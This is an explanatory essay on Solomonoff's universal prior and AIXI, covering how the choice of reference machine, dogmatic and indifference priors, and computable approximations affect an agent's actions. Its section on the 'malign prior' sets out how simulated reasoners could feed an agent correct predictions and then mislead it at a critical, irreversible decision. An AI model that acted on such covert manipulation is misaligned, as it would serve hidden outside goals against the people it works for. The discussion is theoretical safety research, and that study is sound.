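An agent that knows only that some computer program could simulate its world needs a prior over all computable hypotheses. The best-known is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so each universal computer has its own version of the prior. Switching between versions changes an agent's total prediction error by a bounded amount, but no similar limit applies to its actions.

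### Solomonoff's prior

A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any other computer's programs after first reading a suitable interpreter. The reference machine U is the universal machine whose program lengths set the weights of the prior. If fair coin flips supply U's program, a given program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's prior M_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when it runs such a random program. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so M_U(x) is at least 2^(−K_U(x)).

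This limits how often a predictor that uses M_U can be wrong. Suppose the data are the binary digits of √2, and the shortest program that prints them all has 300 bits. M_U gives the digits seen so far a probability of at least 2^(−300), however many there are. Each time the predictor guesses the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the data so far falls by at least half. The predictor can make at most 300 mistakes in total. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites an earlier result of Hutter's that gives a similar bound for every computable sequence.

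### The invariance theorem

Suppose an interpreter of c bits lets U run the programs of another machine V. The interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x is a program for U, so for every x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

If machine U can simulate machine V with an interpreter of c bits, the invariance theorem implies that a predictor using U loses at most c bits more in total than one using V, on any data. The limit on its mistakes also rises by at most c. Agents that share a list of hypotheses have the same kind of finite limit on their total disagreement. With a 10-bit interpreter, the total expected divergence is at most 6.9 nats.

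*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that specialists in algorithmic information theory therefore consider the choice of machine mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

However, the constant can be huge. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines tossing a coin a million times and calling the result s. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its program starts with 0, and if the program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but gives s a probability above 1/2. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the second machine takes one extra bit, while running the second machine's programs on the ordinary one takes about a million.

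This odd machine does little harm to prediction. Suppose we adapt it to predict a sequence one bit at a time. If the data depart from s, the first differing bit rules out the extra hypothesis, and the predictor has lost one bit more than it would have with the ordinary machine.

### Why the theorem does not protect AIXI's actions

AIXI plans with a mixture ξ of programs that read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine still adds at most a fixed number of bits to AIXI's total loss in predicting these observations and rewards, whatever actions it takes.

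Even when the number of errors is bounded, one of them can matter a great deal. A change of 10 bits can lower a hypothesis's prior from 0.5 to about 0.001. If going through a one-way door is good under that hypothesis, the agent may no longer go through it.

The bound also counts only errors about what the agent observes, so, like on-policy convergence, it leaves out errors about actions AIXI never takes. Leike and Hutter construct bad universal priors to prove that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

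### The indifference prior

Suppose only the agent's first m rewards count, and it chooses action 0 or 1 at each step. Leike and Hutter build a machine that reads the first m bits of its program as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine switches the agent's action to the other one before passing it to an ordinary program.

Since every mask is equally likely, the ordinary program receives a random action whatever the agent does. If action 0 originally had an expected reward of 0.9 and action 1 had 0.2, both now have 0.55. The agent cannot learn the mask, because each step has its own independent bit. Every policy therefore has the same value, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

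This machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays fixed. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural.

### The dogmatic prior

Their other construction works for any lifetime. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always do nothing". The environment ν copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent takes an action that π would not take, ν pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The new mixture is

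ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight. The weights on ν and ξ add up to less than 1, which the definition allows. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), respectively.

With ε = 0.01, the agent starts with a weight of 0.990 on ν. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the evidence never favors either one and the weight on ν stays at 0.990. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most

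0.990 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

If following π is worth more than 0.01 under ξ, π's action is therefore the only optimal one.

The agent still predicts well. The mixture ξ′ assigns every history along π exactly 0.505 times the probability that ξ does, so its total loss is 0.986 bits greater. This difference arises only because the weights don't add up to 1, and after rescaling, the two mixtures make identical predictions along π.

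Suppose π always chooses a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5, and ξ assigns 99% probability to another arm giving a reward of 1. An agent with the prior ξ would try the other arm immediately, but one with the dogmatic prior never does. A growing horizon eventually led even a pessimistic agent to experiment in the earlier two-armed bandit, but it does not help here because the agent expects the punishment to last forever.

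If the agent departed from the policy once and received any reward above 0, it would know that ν was false and would act on ξ from then on. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, where a policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI sticks to it and does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward soon learns to expect almost no reward at the steps where the policy is wrong, so it departs from the policy there.

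Orseau's "good enough effect" (2010, 2013) arises for every universal prior. With an unlucky choice of reference machine, the prior can also be dogmatic, and the agent may then never explore at all, even in a simple bandit problem.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

The same construction can make AIXI closely imitate any computable policy π. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps account for 99% of the total discount weight. Only finitely many histories are possible in those steps, and following π has a positive value under ξ after each of them. If ε is smaller than all those values, AIXI copies π for 459 steps, so its value in any environment is within 0.01 of π's.

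This affects a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its value averaged over all computable environments, with weights from Solomonoff's prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that with different machines,

- some version of AIXI scores as close as we like to the lowest possible score;
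- for any given AIXI, some machine gives it a score near 0 while other policies score near 1;
- any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine.

The middle result follows from putting almost all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If that environment's weight is 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

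*From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as optimal because no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is true for any fixed reference machine, but the optimal agent depends on which machine is chosen.

AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the reference machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy π has this property when the class contains all computable environments. If another policy departs from π after some history, there is an environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it cannot dominate π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

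### In what sense the change is small

The dogmatic prior is a large change in total variation. Suppose ξ originally gave ν a weight of 2^(−100). The rescaled dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 0.990, so the two priors are about 0.990 apart, close to the maximum of 1. The log-ratio distance between them is also large, at about 74. The earlier bound on expected loss is twice the total variation distance, so it allows a loss of any size here.

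The two priors can still be close in description length, the measure of closeness used in the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter list upper bounds on the sizes of the interpreters (which they call compilers) needed to run each bad machine on the original machine U and vice versa.

| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on U | Bits needed to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
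| Dogmatic prior for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

K is the length of the shortest description on U. For ε = 0.01, the last entry is 7 bits. If π is also simple, both interpreters for the dogmatic prior can be short. The indifference prior for a million steps has a short interpreter in one direction, because the number one million is easy to describe, but the interpreter in the other direction takes a million bits.

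The theorem about dogmatic priors therefore shows that a change that counts as unimportant in algorithmic information theory can make an agent follow any policy, but not that an error of 0.01 in total variation can do so.

### A small contamination

The same environment ν can also affect an agent through a change that is small in total variation. Suppose the agent's prior is

(1 − q)ξ + qν

with a small q. This is at most q away from ξ. Let V be the value of following π, which is the same under ξ and ν, and suppose that departing now would gain g under ξ. With the contaminated prior, departing is worth (1 − q)(V + g), so it is worse than following π once

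q > g / (V + g)

| Value of following π | Expected gain from departing | Contamination above which the agent does not depart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.17% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.1% |

A small contamination can deter an agent only from departures with a small expected gain. At V = 0.6, a contamination of 1% matters only if the gain is below about 0.006, which is consistent with the earlier bound of 0.02 on the loss. An agent that is already doing well is easier to deter because it has more to lose.

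The loss in the actual world can be much larger. An expected gain of 0.01 might come from a 1-in-40 chance of earning 0.4 more at every step forever. With a contamination of 2%, the agent never takes that chance, and if the better reward exists, it loses 0.4 at every step. Its weight on ν stays at 2% however long it follows π.

Every universal prior contains some contamination of this kind for each computable policy, because ν is computable. The amount depends on the machine. If describing the threat takes b bits more than describing ξ, the threat's weight relative to ξ is about 2^(−b). In the example with V = 0.6 and g = 0.01, the threat would deter the agent only if b were less than 6. On a machine where specifying π and the punishment takes 20 bits, the threat could deter the agent only from gains below about one millionth.

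### Looking for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a reference machine with a threat built into it. Müller tried to make this precise with the idea that a contrived machine, like the odd one that prints a million-bit string, should be hard for other machines to emulate.

Müller therefore considers a random walk over universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit of its program, it handles the rest of the program as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. It skips any move to a machine that isn't universal. From the odd machine in the example, the walk always moves to the ordinary one at the first step, because reading a 0 would leave a machine that can only print s, which isn't universal. To return, the walk must read a particular sequence of about a million bits. If the walk had a stationary distribution, the long-run share of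 time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine.

Müller proves that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof uses an endless series of machines, in which the i-th machine reads i bits and passes to the next one unless all of them are 0. Starting from the first machine, the probability of following the series forever is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

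so the walk can drift away and never return. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but the result then depends on which set one picks.

Müller also argues more generally that no method of this kind can single out one set of machines, because renaming the outputs of every machine in a set gives another set that is just as good. For an agent, renaming can turn high rewards into low ones and vice versa. If a machine runs U's programs but replaces every reward r by 1 − r, maximizing reward under its prior is equivalent to minimizing reward under ξ, so the agent begins with the first action of the worst policy under ξ.

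These results don't mean that all machines are equally reasonable. One sensible requirement is that a machine should give threats and promises equal weight. Suppose the prior also gives weight q to an environment that copies ξ along π but gives reward 1 forever after a departure. With V = 0.6 and q = 1.6%, the agent then departs for any gain above about 0.0034, instead of 0.01. If V is 0.5, the threat and the promise cancel exactly. Leike and Hutter mention a related proposal by Legg and Veness to choose a symmetric prior under which a random policy scores 1/2. Requirements like these exclude the dogmatic prior, but many machines would still satisfy them.

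### Requiring short interpreters

Another proposal is to accept only machines with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, and perhaps require a short interpreter in the other direction too. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its interpreter needs m bits. It works less well against the dogmatic prior, whose interpreter needs only 7 bits in one direction for ε = 0.01 and not many in the other if π is simple. The machine that reverses rewards also passes, since the same short instruction makes the swap and undoes it.

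The invariance theorem alone can guarantee an action only if the interpreters are extremely short. Two different machines need interpreters of at least one bit in each direction. At one bit each, each prior gives any outcome at least half the weight that the other gives it, so the ratio between the priors can be up to four times as large for one outcome as for another. By the earlier result for bounded ratios, the agents' probabilities for an event can then differ by up to 1/3. The margin argument then protects the best action only if it leads by more than 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few decisions are that clear. With ten bits in each direction, the probabilities can differ by up to 0.998, which makes the guarantee practically worthless.

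Leike and Hutter point out a more basic problem, which is that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

### Learning from long experience

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences of data. If we first give the predictor everything already known, perhaps all of science, the sequence is long from the start and the choice of machine has little influence on the predictions that follow.

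They support this with a bound on future errors, which depends on how hard it is to describe the true environment given the data so far. Suppose the data are endless copies of one image that takes about a million bits to describe. Before the first copy, the bound on total future error is about a million. After one copy, the bound is a small constant, because "repeat the image" is a short description.

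This reply works well for prediction but only partly for action. Data gathered while an agent follows π are no evidence for or against ν, even if they span centuries. But earlier experience that includes departures from π with good outcomes rules ν out. An agent that starts with records of what happened when others took many different actions is therefore much less exposed to this problem than one that has only its own history. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice and suggests a similar remedy, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train on it.

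Even varied experience can't rule out a threat that has not yet begun. A version of ν could ignore all departures during the first n steps and punish only later ones. If we choose the machine before seeing the data, this version needs extra bits to specify n. A typical number near a billion takes about 30 bits, which reduces the threat's weight by a factor of about a billion. A simple number such as 2³⁰ takes fewer bits. Rathmanner and Hutter note the same pattern in prediction. After a long run of ones, M gives a zero slightly more probability at a simple position such as 1,000,000 than at 982,093. But someone who chooses the machine after seeing the data can make a delayed threat as probable as they like, however long the data are.

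### Averaging over machines

If no single machine is clearly right, an agent could spread its prior over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) develops this idea for prediction. It puts a "hyperprior" on universal machines, averages their Solomonoff priors, and updates the machines' weights on a set of sequences.

Young proves that the priors produced by averaging over machines are exactly the Solomonoff priors of single machines. Averaging therefore can't exclude the dogmatic prior, since some hyperprior produces it. Young acknowledges that the averaged prior depends on the hyperprior just as the original prior depends on the machine.

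An average over reference machines can still be safer than a single machine if it gives contrived machines little weight. Suppose a hyperprior gives weight h to the machine with the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01, and the rest to a machine with the prior ξ. The weight on ν is then 0.990 × h. If h = 1/2, this weight is 0.495, which is enough to prevent any departure from π when V = 0.6. Even a certain reward of 1 forever would be only 0.4 better than following π, and a departure with a gain of 0.4 is worthwhile only if the weight on ν is below 40%. A departure with an expected gain of 0.01 is worthwhile only if h is below about 1.7%.

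The hyperprior can also be updated on data. If the machine that generates the sequences has a weight of 1/1000, the total excess loss over the whole set of sequences is at most 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per sequence for a set of 1,000. But this bound again applies only to predicting the data. If every sequence records an agent that follows π, then after the rescaling the machine with the dogmatic prior predicts them exactly as well as the machine with ξ, so the data leave the relative weights of the two machines unchanged.

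## What approximating Solomonoff's prior preserves

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so an agent using it must act on an approximation. With enough computation, the estimated values of its actions come as close as we like to the exact ones. But the agent can't tell how close its estimates are, and when two actions are tied or nearly tied for best, it may never settle on one.

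### Running more programs for longer

Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate it from below. A computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x).

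A program that has printed nothing so far may be stuck in a loop or about to print x. Suppose the programs whose output begins with 0 have a total weight of 0.5 so far, and those whose output begins with 1 have 0.2. The programs that haven't printed a bit yet weigh at most 0.3, so M(0) lies between 0.5 and 0.8. This interval narrows as more programs print something, but it never shrinks to a point, because some programs run forever without printing.

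Such intervals are useless after a long history. Suppose the programs known to print the history have a total weight of 2^(−300). A single 20-bit program that is still running has 2^280 times that weight, so if it eventually printed the same history, it would determine almost the whole prediction of the next bit.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) / M(x). The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both rise during the computation, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. If the totals so far are 0.010 for x1 and 0.002 for x0, the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.83. If the computer then finds a program of weight 0.018 that prints x0, the estimate drops to 0.33. Leike and Hutter prove that the ratio is limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of estimates that converges to it, but that no program can approximate it from below.

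The agent cannot compute a bound on the remaining error that shrinks to zero. If it could, M would be computable, and so would a sequence built by always choosing a next bit to which M assigns probability at most 1/2, given the bits before it. M would assign the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t). But some program would print the sequence, and M would never assign those bits a probability below that program's weight. If the program were 300 bits long, its weight would be 2^(−300), and the two bounds would contradict each other at bit 301.

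The same construction works against every computable predictor, including one that spends more time on each new prediction. Each has a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. So no computable predictor keeps the exact prior's limit on mistakes for every computable sequence.

### Ties and the limit of computation

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) ask the same question about actions. They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it.

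Suppose the exact values of actions A and B are both 0.5, and the computer's estimates approach them from below. The estimate for A reaches 0.4, then B's reaches 0.45, then A's reaches 0.475, then B's reaches 0.4875, and so on, so the leading action never stops changing. Either action would be fine, but no finite amount of computation can confirm the tie is exact.

If the margin between the two actions' values is positive, the estimates eventually come within half the margin of their limits, and from then on the better action always has the higher estimate. But the agent can't tell when it has reached this point. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while the other gives 1 forever if a certain program halts and very little if it doesn't. The better action leads by at least 1/8 in either case. An agent that approximates the values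 prefers the first action while the program runs and switches if it halts. Even after running for a century, the program may still halt and cause the switch. A computable rule that always chose the better action would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. Whether it is limit computable depends on the definition of value. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counts only the rewards in histories that never end, and under it AIXI is not limit computable on some machines, even approximately. If rewards count until a history ends, an ε-optimal version, whose value is within ε of the best after every history, is limit computable on every machine.

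Exact optimality is harder because of ties. In one of Leike and Hutter's environments, action β always gives a reward of 1, and action α gives the same reward only if every program on an infinite list halts. An agent that prefers α in a tie would have to confirm that they all halt. Always taking β would be just as good, so the difficulty comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

An ε-optimal agent can avoid endless switching by keeping its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by some margin, such as ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch is a real improvement, so the agent can switch only finitely many times. The tolerance for a single choice must be smaller than the tolerance for the whole policy, because the agent may lose a little at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the single-choice tolerance must be about a hundred times smaller.

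Leike and Hutter consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies mild, partly because ε can shrink over time. They are right about expected value, but two ε-optimal agents with the same prior can still act differently. In the earlier two-armed example, with a prior of 0.090 that the unknown arm is good, trying it is only 0.0005 worse than refusing. If ε is 0.001, one agent may try the arm while the other never does.

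### Dropping some of the hypotheses

At any stage of the computation, the agent's prior in effect leaves out the unfinished programs. If these have a total weight of δ and the agent rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the truncated prior is δ away from the full one in total variation, so the general bound on the expected loss is 2δ.

For truncation, the loss is at most δ. The full prior is (1 − δ)Q + δR, where Q covers the hypotheses the agent kept and R those it dropped. The agent's policy is the best one under Q, so it can lose only under R, which has weight δ and where the loss is at most 1.

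This guarantee applies before any data arrive. If the retained hypotheses gave the data a low probability, the dropped ones may matter a great deal, as in the earlier examples of amplification. This can happen even when δ is one in a million, if the dropped hypotheses would have predicted a long enough run of bits with certainty while the retained ones gave each bit a probability of 1/2.

| Bits observed | Posterior weight the dropped hypotheses would have had |
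|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.999 |

The possible loss on later decisions grows with the weight of the dropped hypotheses. Under the full prior, the probability that this weight ever passes 1/2 is at most 2δ, or two in a million. But if the true hypothesis is among those dropped, the weight may well pass 1/2.

If the agent dropped the true hypothesis from its prior, no amount of data can restore it. In the earlier example, the shortest program for the digits of √2 has 300 bits. An agent that keeps only programs of up to 250 bits may find nothing better than treating the digits as coin flips. It would then get about 500,000 of the first million digits wrong, while an agent with the full prior would get at most 300 wrong.

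Truncation can also stop an agent from ever exploring. With a growing horizon, every agent that gave the unknown arm a nonzero chance of being good eventually tried it, but truncation can lower that chance from, say, 0.0001 to zero.

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two defenses of Solomonoff's prior are incompatible. Defenders answer worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that the different versions converge, and worries about computability by pointing to approximations. But every computable probability distribution over sequences gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Absolute continuity then fails, so their predictions aren't guaranteed to merge. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore the guarantee, but would mean assuming more about the world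 than that it is computable.

### Probability that goes missing

M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more. Functions with this property are called semimeasures, and the missing amount is the semimeasure loss. The agent can't remove these programs, since no algorithm can identify them all. Leike and Hutter prove that on some machines the prior without them is not even limit computable.

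To choose actions, an agent must interpret the missing probability. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations. The usual one is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and its rewards stop. The other is that the hypothesis has failed to predict what comes next, so the agent is ignorant about it. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

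The two readings can lead to different actions. In an environment called "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the probability is lost before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
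|---|---|---|
| Count only histories that never end | 1 | 0 |
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, if 0 is a possible reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, if every reward is 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best action changes between the third and fourth rows, although the probabilities the agent assigns are the same throughout. Wyeth and Hutter compute the worst-case values with a Choquet integral, which takes the lowest expected utility over all the ways of assigning the missing probability. When the lowest possible reward is 0, this equals the value on the death reading, because the worst that can happen is to receive no further reward.

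On the death reading, even the zero point of the reward scale affects which action the agent prefers. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 is worth −2 and action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may end its life. In an environment that never ended, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's preferences.

The worst-case reading is easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a computer can approximate a continuous, nonnegative utility from below, it can also approximate the worst-case value from below. On the death reading, the value generally can't be approximated this way if rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that an agent could accept the ignorance reading without being pessimistic, and look for a principled way to rescale instead.

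### What particular approximations keep

The most direct computable version of Solomonoff's prior keeps every program up to some length and running time. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), one commenter proposes a uniform prior over programs of N bits that run for at most T steps. If a predictor needs only K bits, the other N − K bits can be anything, so it gets about 2^(−K) of the weight. The total prediction loss relative to any predictor within the limits is at most about K bits, just as with the full prior. Another commenter objects that the time limit would exclude a full simulation of our universe. The reply is that scientists rarely predict things that way and instead use approximations that need less computation, which could fit within the limit. This is a good reply about prediction, but the bound on prediction loss doesn't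 cover actions the agent never takes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes a program by its length and the logarithm of its running time, with no sharp cutoff. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets a weight of roughly 2^(−ℓ) / t. Suppose a 300-bit program needs n² steps to print n digits. For a million digits, the time penalty is about 40 bits, so the limit on mistakes rises from 300 to 340. If printing n digits took 2^n steps, the penalty would be n bits, and the limit would be useless because it would exceed the number of digits. This limit also applies only to predictions, not to the agent's actions. The dogmatic prior's threat still works under the time penalty, because checking whether an agent has departed from a simple policy takes very little time.

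Hutter's AIXItl has a guarantee about action. It considers policies up to a given length and computing time per step, and keeps those it can prove never overestimate their own value. At each step it follows the one with the highest estimate. Wyeth and Hutter note that being able to approximate values from below helps to prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system. The values are still defined by one reference machine's prior, so AIXItl depends on the choice of machine, as AIXI does.

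MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, keeps far fewer hypotheses but computes their Bayesian mixture exactly. Each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits of the history. The mixture includes all such trees, with more weight on smaller ones, and a method called context tree weighting computes it in time proportional to D per bit. After n bits, the mixture's prediction loss relative to any tree is at most the tree's description length plus about ½ log₂ n bits for each context the tree distinguishes. For a tree with four contexts and a million bits of data, this is less than 50 bits.

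The trees can't represent a lasting effect of something that happened more than D bits ago, unless later observations still show it. If an early choice has such an effect, the true environment is outside the class, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it. The agent chooses actions by simulating possible futures from the mixture. As the number of simulations grows, its estimates approach the best value over a fixed horizon under this mixture, so the guarantee about action is relative to the trees, not to Solomonoff's prior. With a limited number of simulations, the choice between nearly equal actions is largely random. For example, if each of two actions gets 1,000 simulated returns with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their expected returns differ by 0.0005, the agent picks the worse one about 49% of the time.

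Neural networks can learn an approximation from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine. A network that minimizes its average logarithmic loss on such data must reproduce the probabilities of the process that generated them, so with unlimited data, network capacity and running time, it would match Solomonoff's predictions. Larger networks came closer to those predictions, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) extended the method to real data and found that networks learned faster and generalized better if they were first trained on random computation.

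For a real network, the guarantee holds only on average over programs. If the network's expected loss on a whole sequence is 0.01 bits above the minimum, its excess loss on a particular sequence with a weight of 2^(−20) could still be about 10,000 bits, because that sequence has only about a millionth of the weight in the average. The guarantee also covers only prediction, since the network takes no actions.

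### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior may favor hypotheses that predict correctly until an important choice and then mislead the agent. Xu (2020) develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have high weight. Some simple universes may produce intelligent beings with goals. These beings could work out that their universe has weight in the prior and that agents elsewhere use the prior to make decisions. They could then simulate such an agent's world and write correct predictions of its observations where a short program would read them. When the agent faced a decision they cared about, they would change the predictions so that it acted as they wanted.

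For this to work, the program that simulates the beings must be about as short as the one that describes the agent's universe directly. The direct program must also pick out the place in that universe where the agent's data come from, which may take many bits. The beings can find that place themselves by looking for important decisions. Xu guesses that they could focus on the one in a million to one in a billion universes whose reference machines favor them, and perhaps on one in a thousand decisions. This would give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. These are rough guesses, and nobody has calculated the lengths of the programs.

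As long as both hypotheses have predicted correctly, their relative weights depend only on their lengths, and a one-bit difference can change the agent's action. Suppose an agent with no chance to learn more stands at the one-way door from the earlier example. The honest hypothesis predicts a bad outcome and the misleading one predicts a good outcome. If the misleading hypothesis is one bit shorter, it has weight 2/3 and the agent enters, but if it is ten bits longer, it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

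One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu answers that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings decide on it themselves. Another objection is that the influences of beings with different goals would cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe may outweigh all the others, since a program's weight falls exponentially with its length. It may also be hard for the beings to control the places a short program would read, such as the first moments of their universe. According to Christiano, this doesn't put programs that read from their universe at a particular disadvantage, because programs that just predict correctly must also read from a complicated place.

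The limit on total prediction error doesn't restrict when the errors occur, as one commenter on Wyeth's post points out in reply to another who relies on the limit for protection. A misleading hypothesis can stay well under a limit of 300 mistakes and still make one false prediction at a critical moment, which can be enough to make the agent take an action it can't undo.

Wyeth long doubted the argument that Solomonoff's prior is malign, but now thinks it isn't obviously flawed. He came to see that Solomonoff induction ignores that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. It therefore treats getting data from a robot or a brain, rather than a dust cloud, as a surprise that needs explaining, and beings who care about decision-makers would explain it. But the argument also requires that their universe be simple, produce life quickly, have enormous computing power, and contain beings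 who care about influencing other universes. The program must also specify when they intervene. Moments that are easy to specify become rarer over time, so an agent that sees no intervention should gradually stop expecting one, though perhaps only after many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

A computable approximation may exclude such hypotheses. Xu suggests that a speed prior might help, because a simulated civilization takes a long time to evolve and to study other universes. With the weights above, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits disappears if the simulation takes 10⁹ to 10¹² times as long as the best honest predictor. Xu also reports Evan Hubinger's counterargument that even a fast program may search for and run other programs that aren't optimized for speed, so the same problem could arise.

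Others think the problem depends little on Solomonoff's prior. A reviewer of Xu's post argues that it could affect any powerful agent that favors simple explanations of its own observations and can reason about which simulations others would run. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also argues that the problem doesn't require Solomonoff induction. These versions of the problem don't need a program that literally simulates another universe, so limiting running time wouldn't rule them out. An agent such as MC-AIXI-CTW is safe from them because its trees are too simple to represent other reasoners, but this also prevents it from learning about any real reasoners it meets.

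## Ways to make actions depend less on the prior

Nobody has found a prior that every agent should use, so researchers have also tried changing how an agent uses its prior to choose actions. An agent can act on a set of priors instead of one, explore more than would be optimal under its prior, defer to someone it trusts, or check how close it is to a different decision before it acts.

### Acting on a set of priors

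An agent that can't decide between a probability of 0.46 and one of 0.56 can keep the whole range. Robust Bayesian statisticians write Γ for such a set of priors, and the Γ-minimax rule picks the action whose highest expected loss over the set is lowest. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived an equivalent rule, called maxmin, by weakening the independence axiom of expected utility theory and adding an axiom of uncertainty aversion. An agent that satisfies their axioms acts as though it had a set of priors and chose the action whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. If the right prior is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least as high as the worst case it calculated.

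The earlier choice was between a safe payoff of 0.5 and a risky payoff of 1 with probability p. A Bayesian takes the risk when p is above 0.5, while a maxmin agent takes it only when the lowest p in its set is above 0.5. In the table, the Bayesian uses the midpoint of each set as its p.

| Set of values for p | Midpoint | Bayesian | Maxmin | Minimax regret: chance of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
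| 0.440 to 0.540 | 0.490 | Safe | Safe | 40% |
| 0.460 to 0.560 | 0.510 | Risky | Safe | 60% |
| 0.499 to 0.599 | 0.549 | Risky | Safe | 99% |
| 0.501 to 0.601 | 0.551 | Risky | Risky | 100% |

The maxmin agent's action still jumps, but at the edge of the set instead of the middle. It changes between the last two rows, although the set moves by only 0.002. The two actions have nearly equal worst cases there, so the choice matters little by the maxmin criterion. But if the midpoint is the right prior, playing safe in the third row has an expected loss of 0.049. A wider set moves the jump further out and increases this loss.

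Minimax regret is a related rule that does remove the jump. The agent may choose at random between actions, using the probabilities that minimize its largest expected shortfall compared with an agent who knew the right p. When the set includes 0.5, it takes the risk with probability (highest p − 0.5) / (width of the set), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the set moves upward, although any single agent still ends up taking one action or the other.

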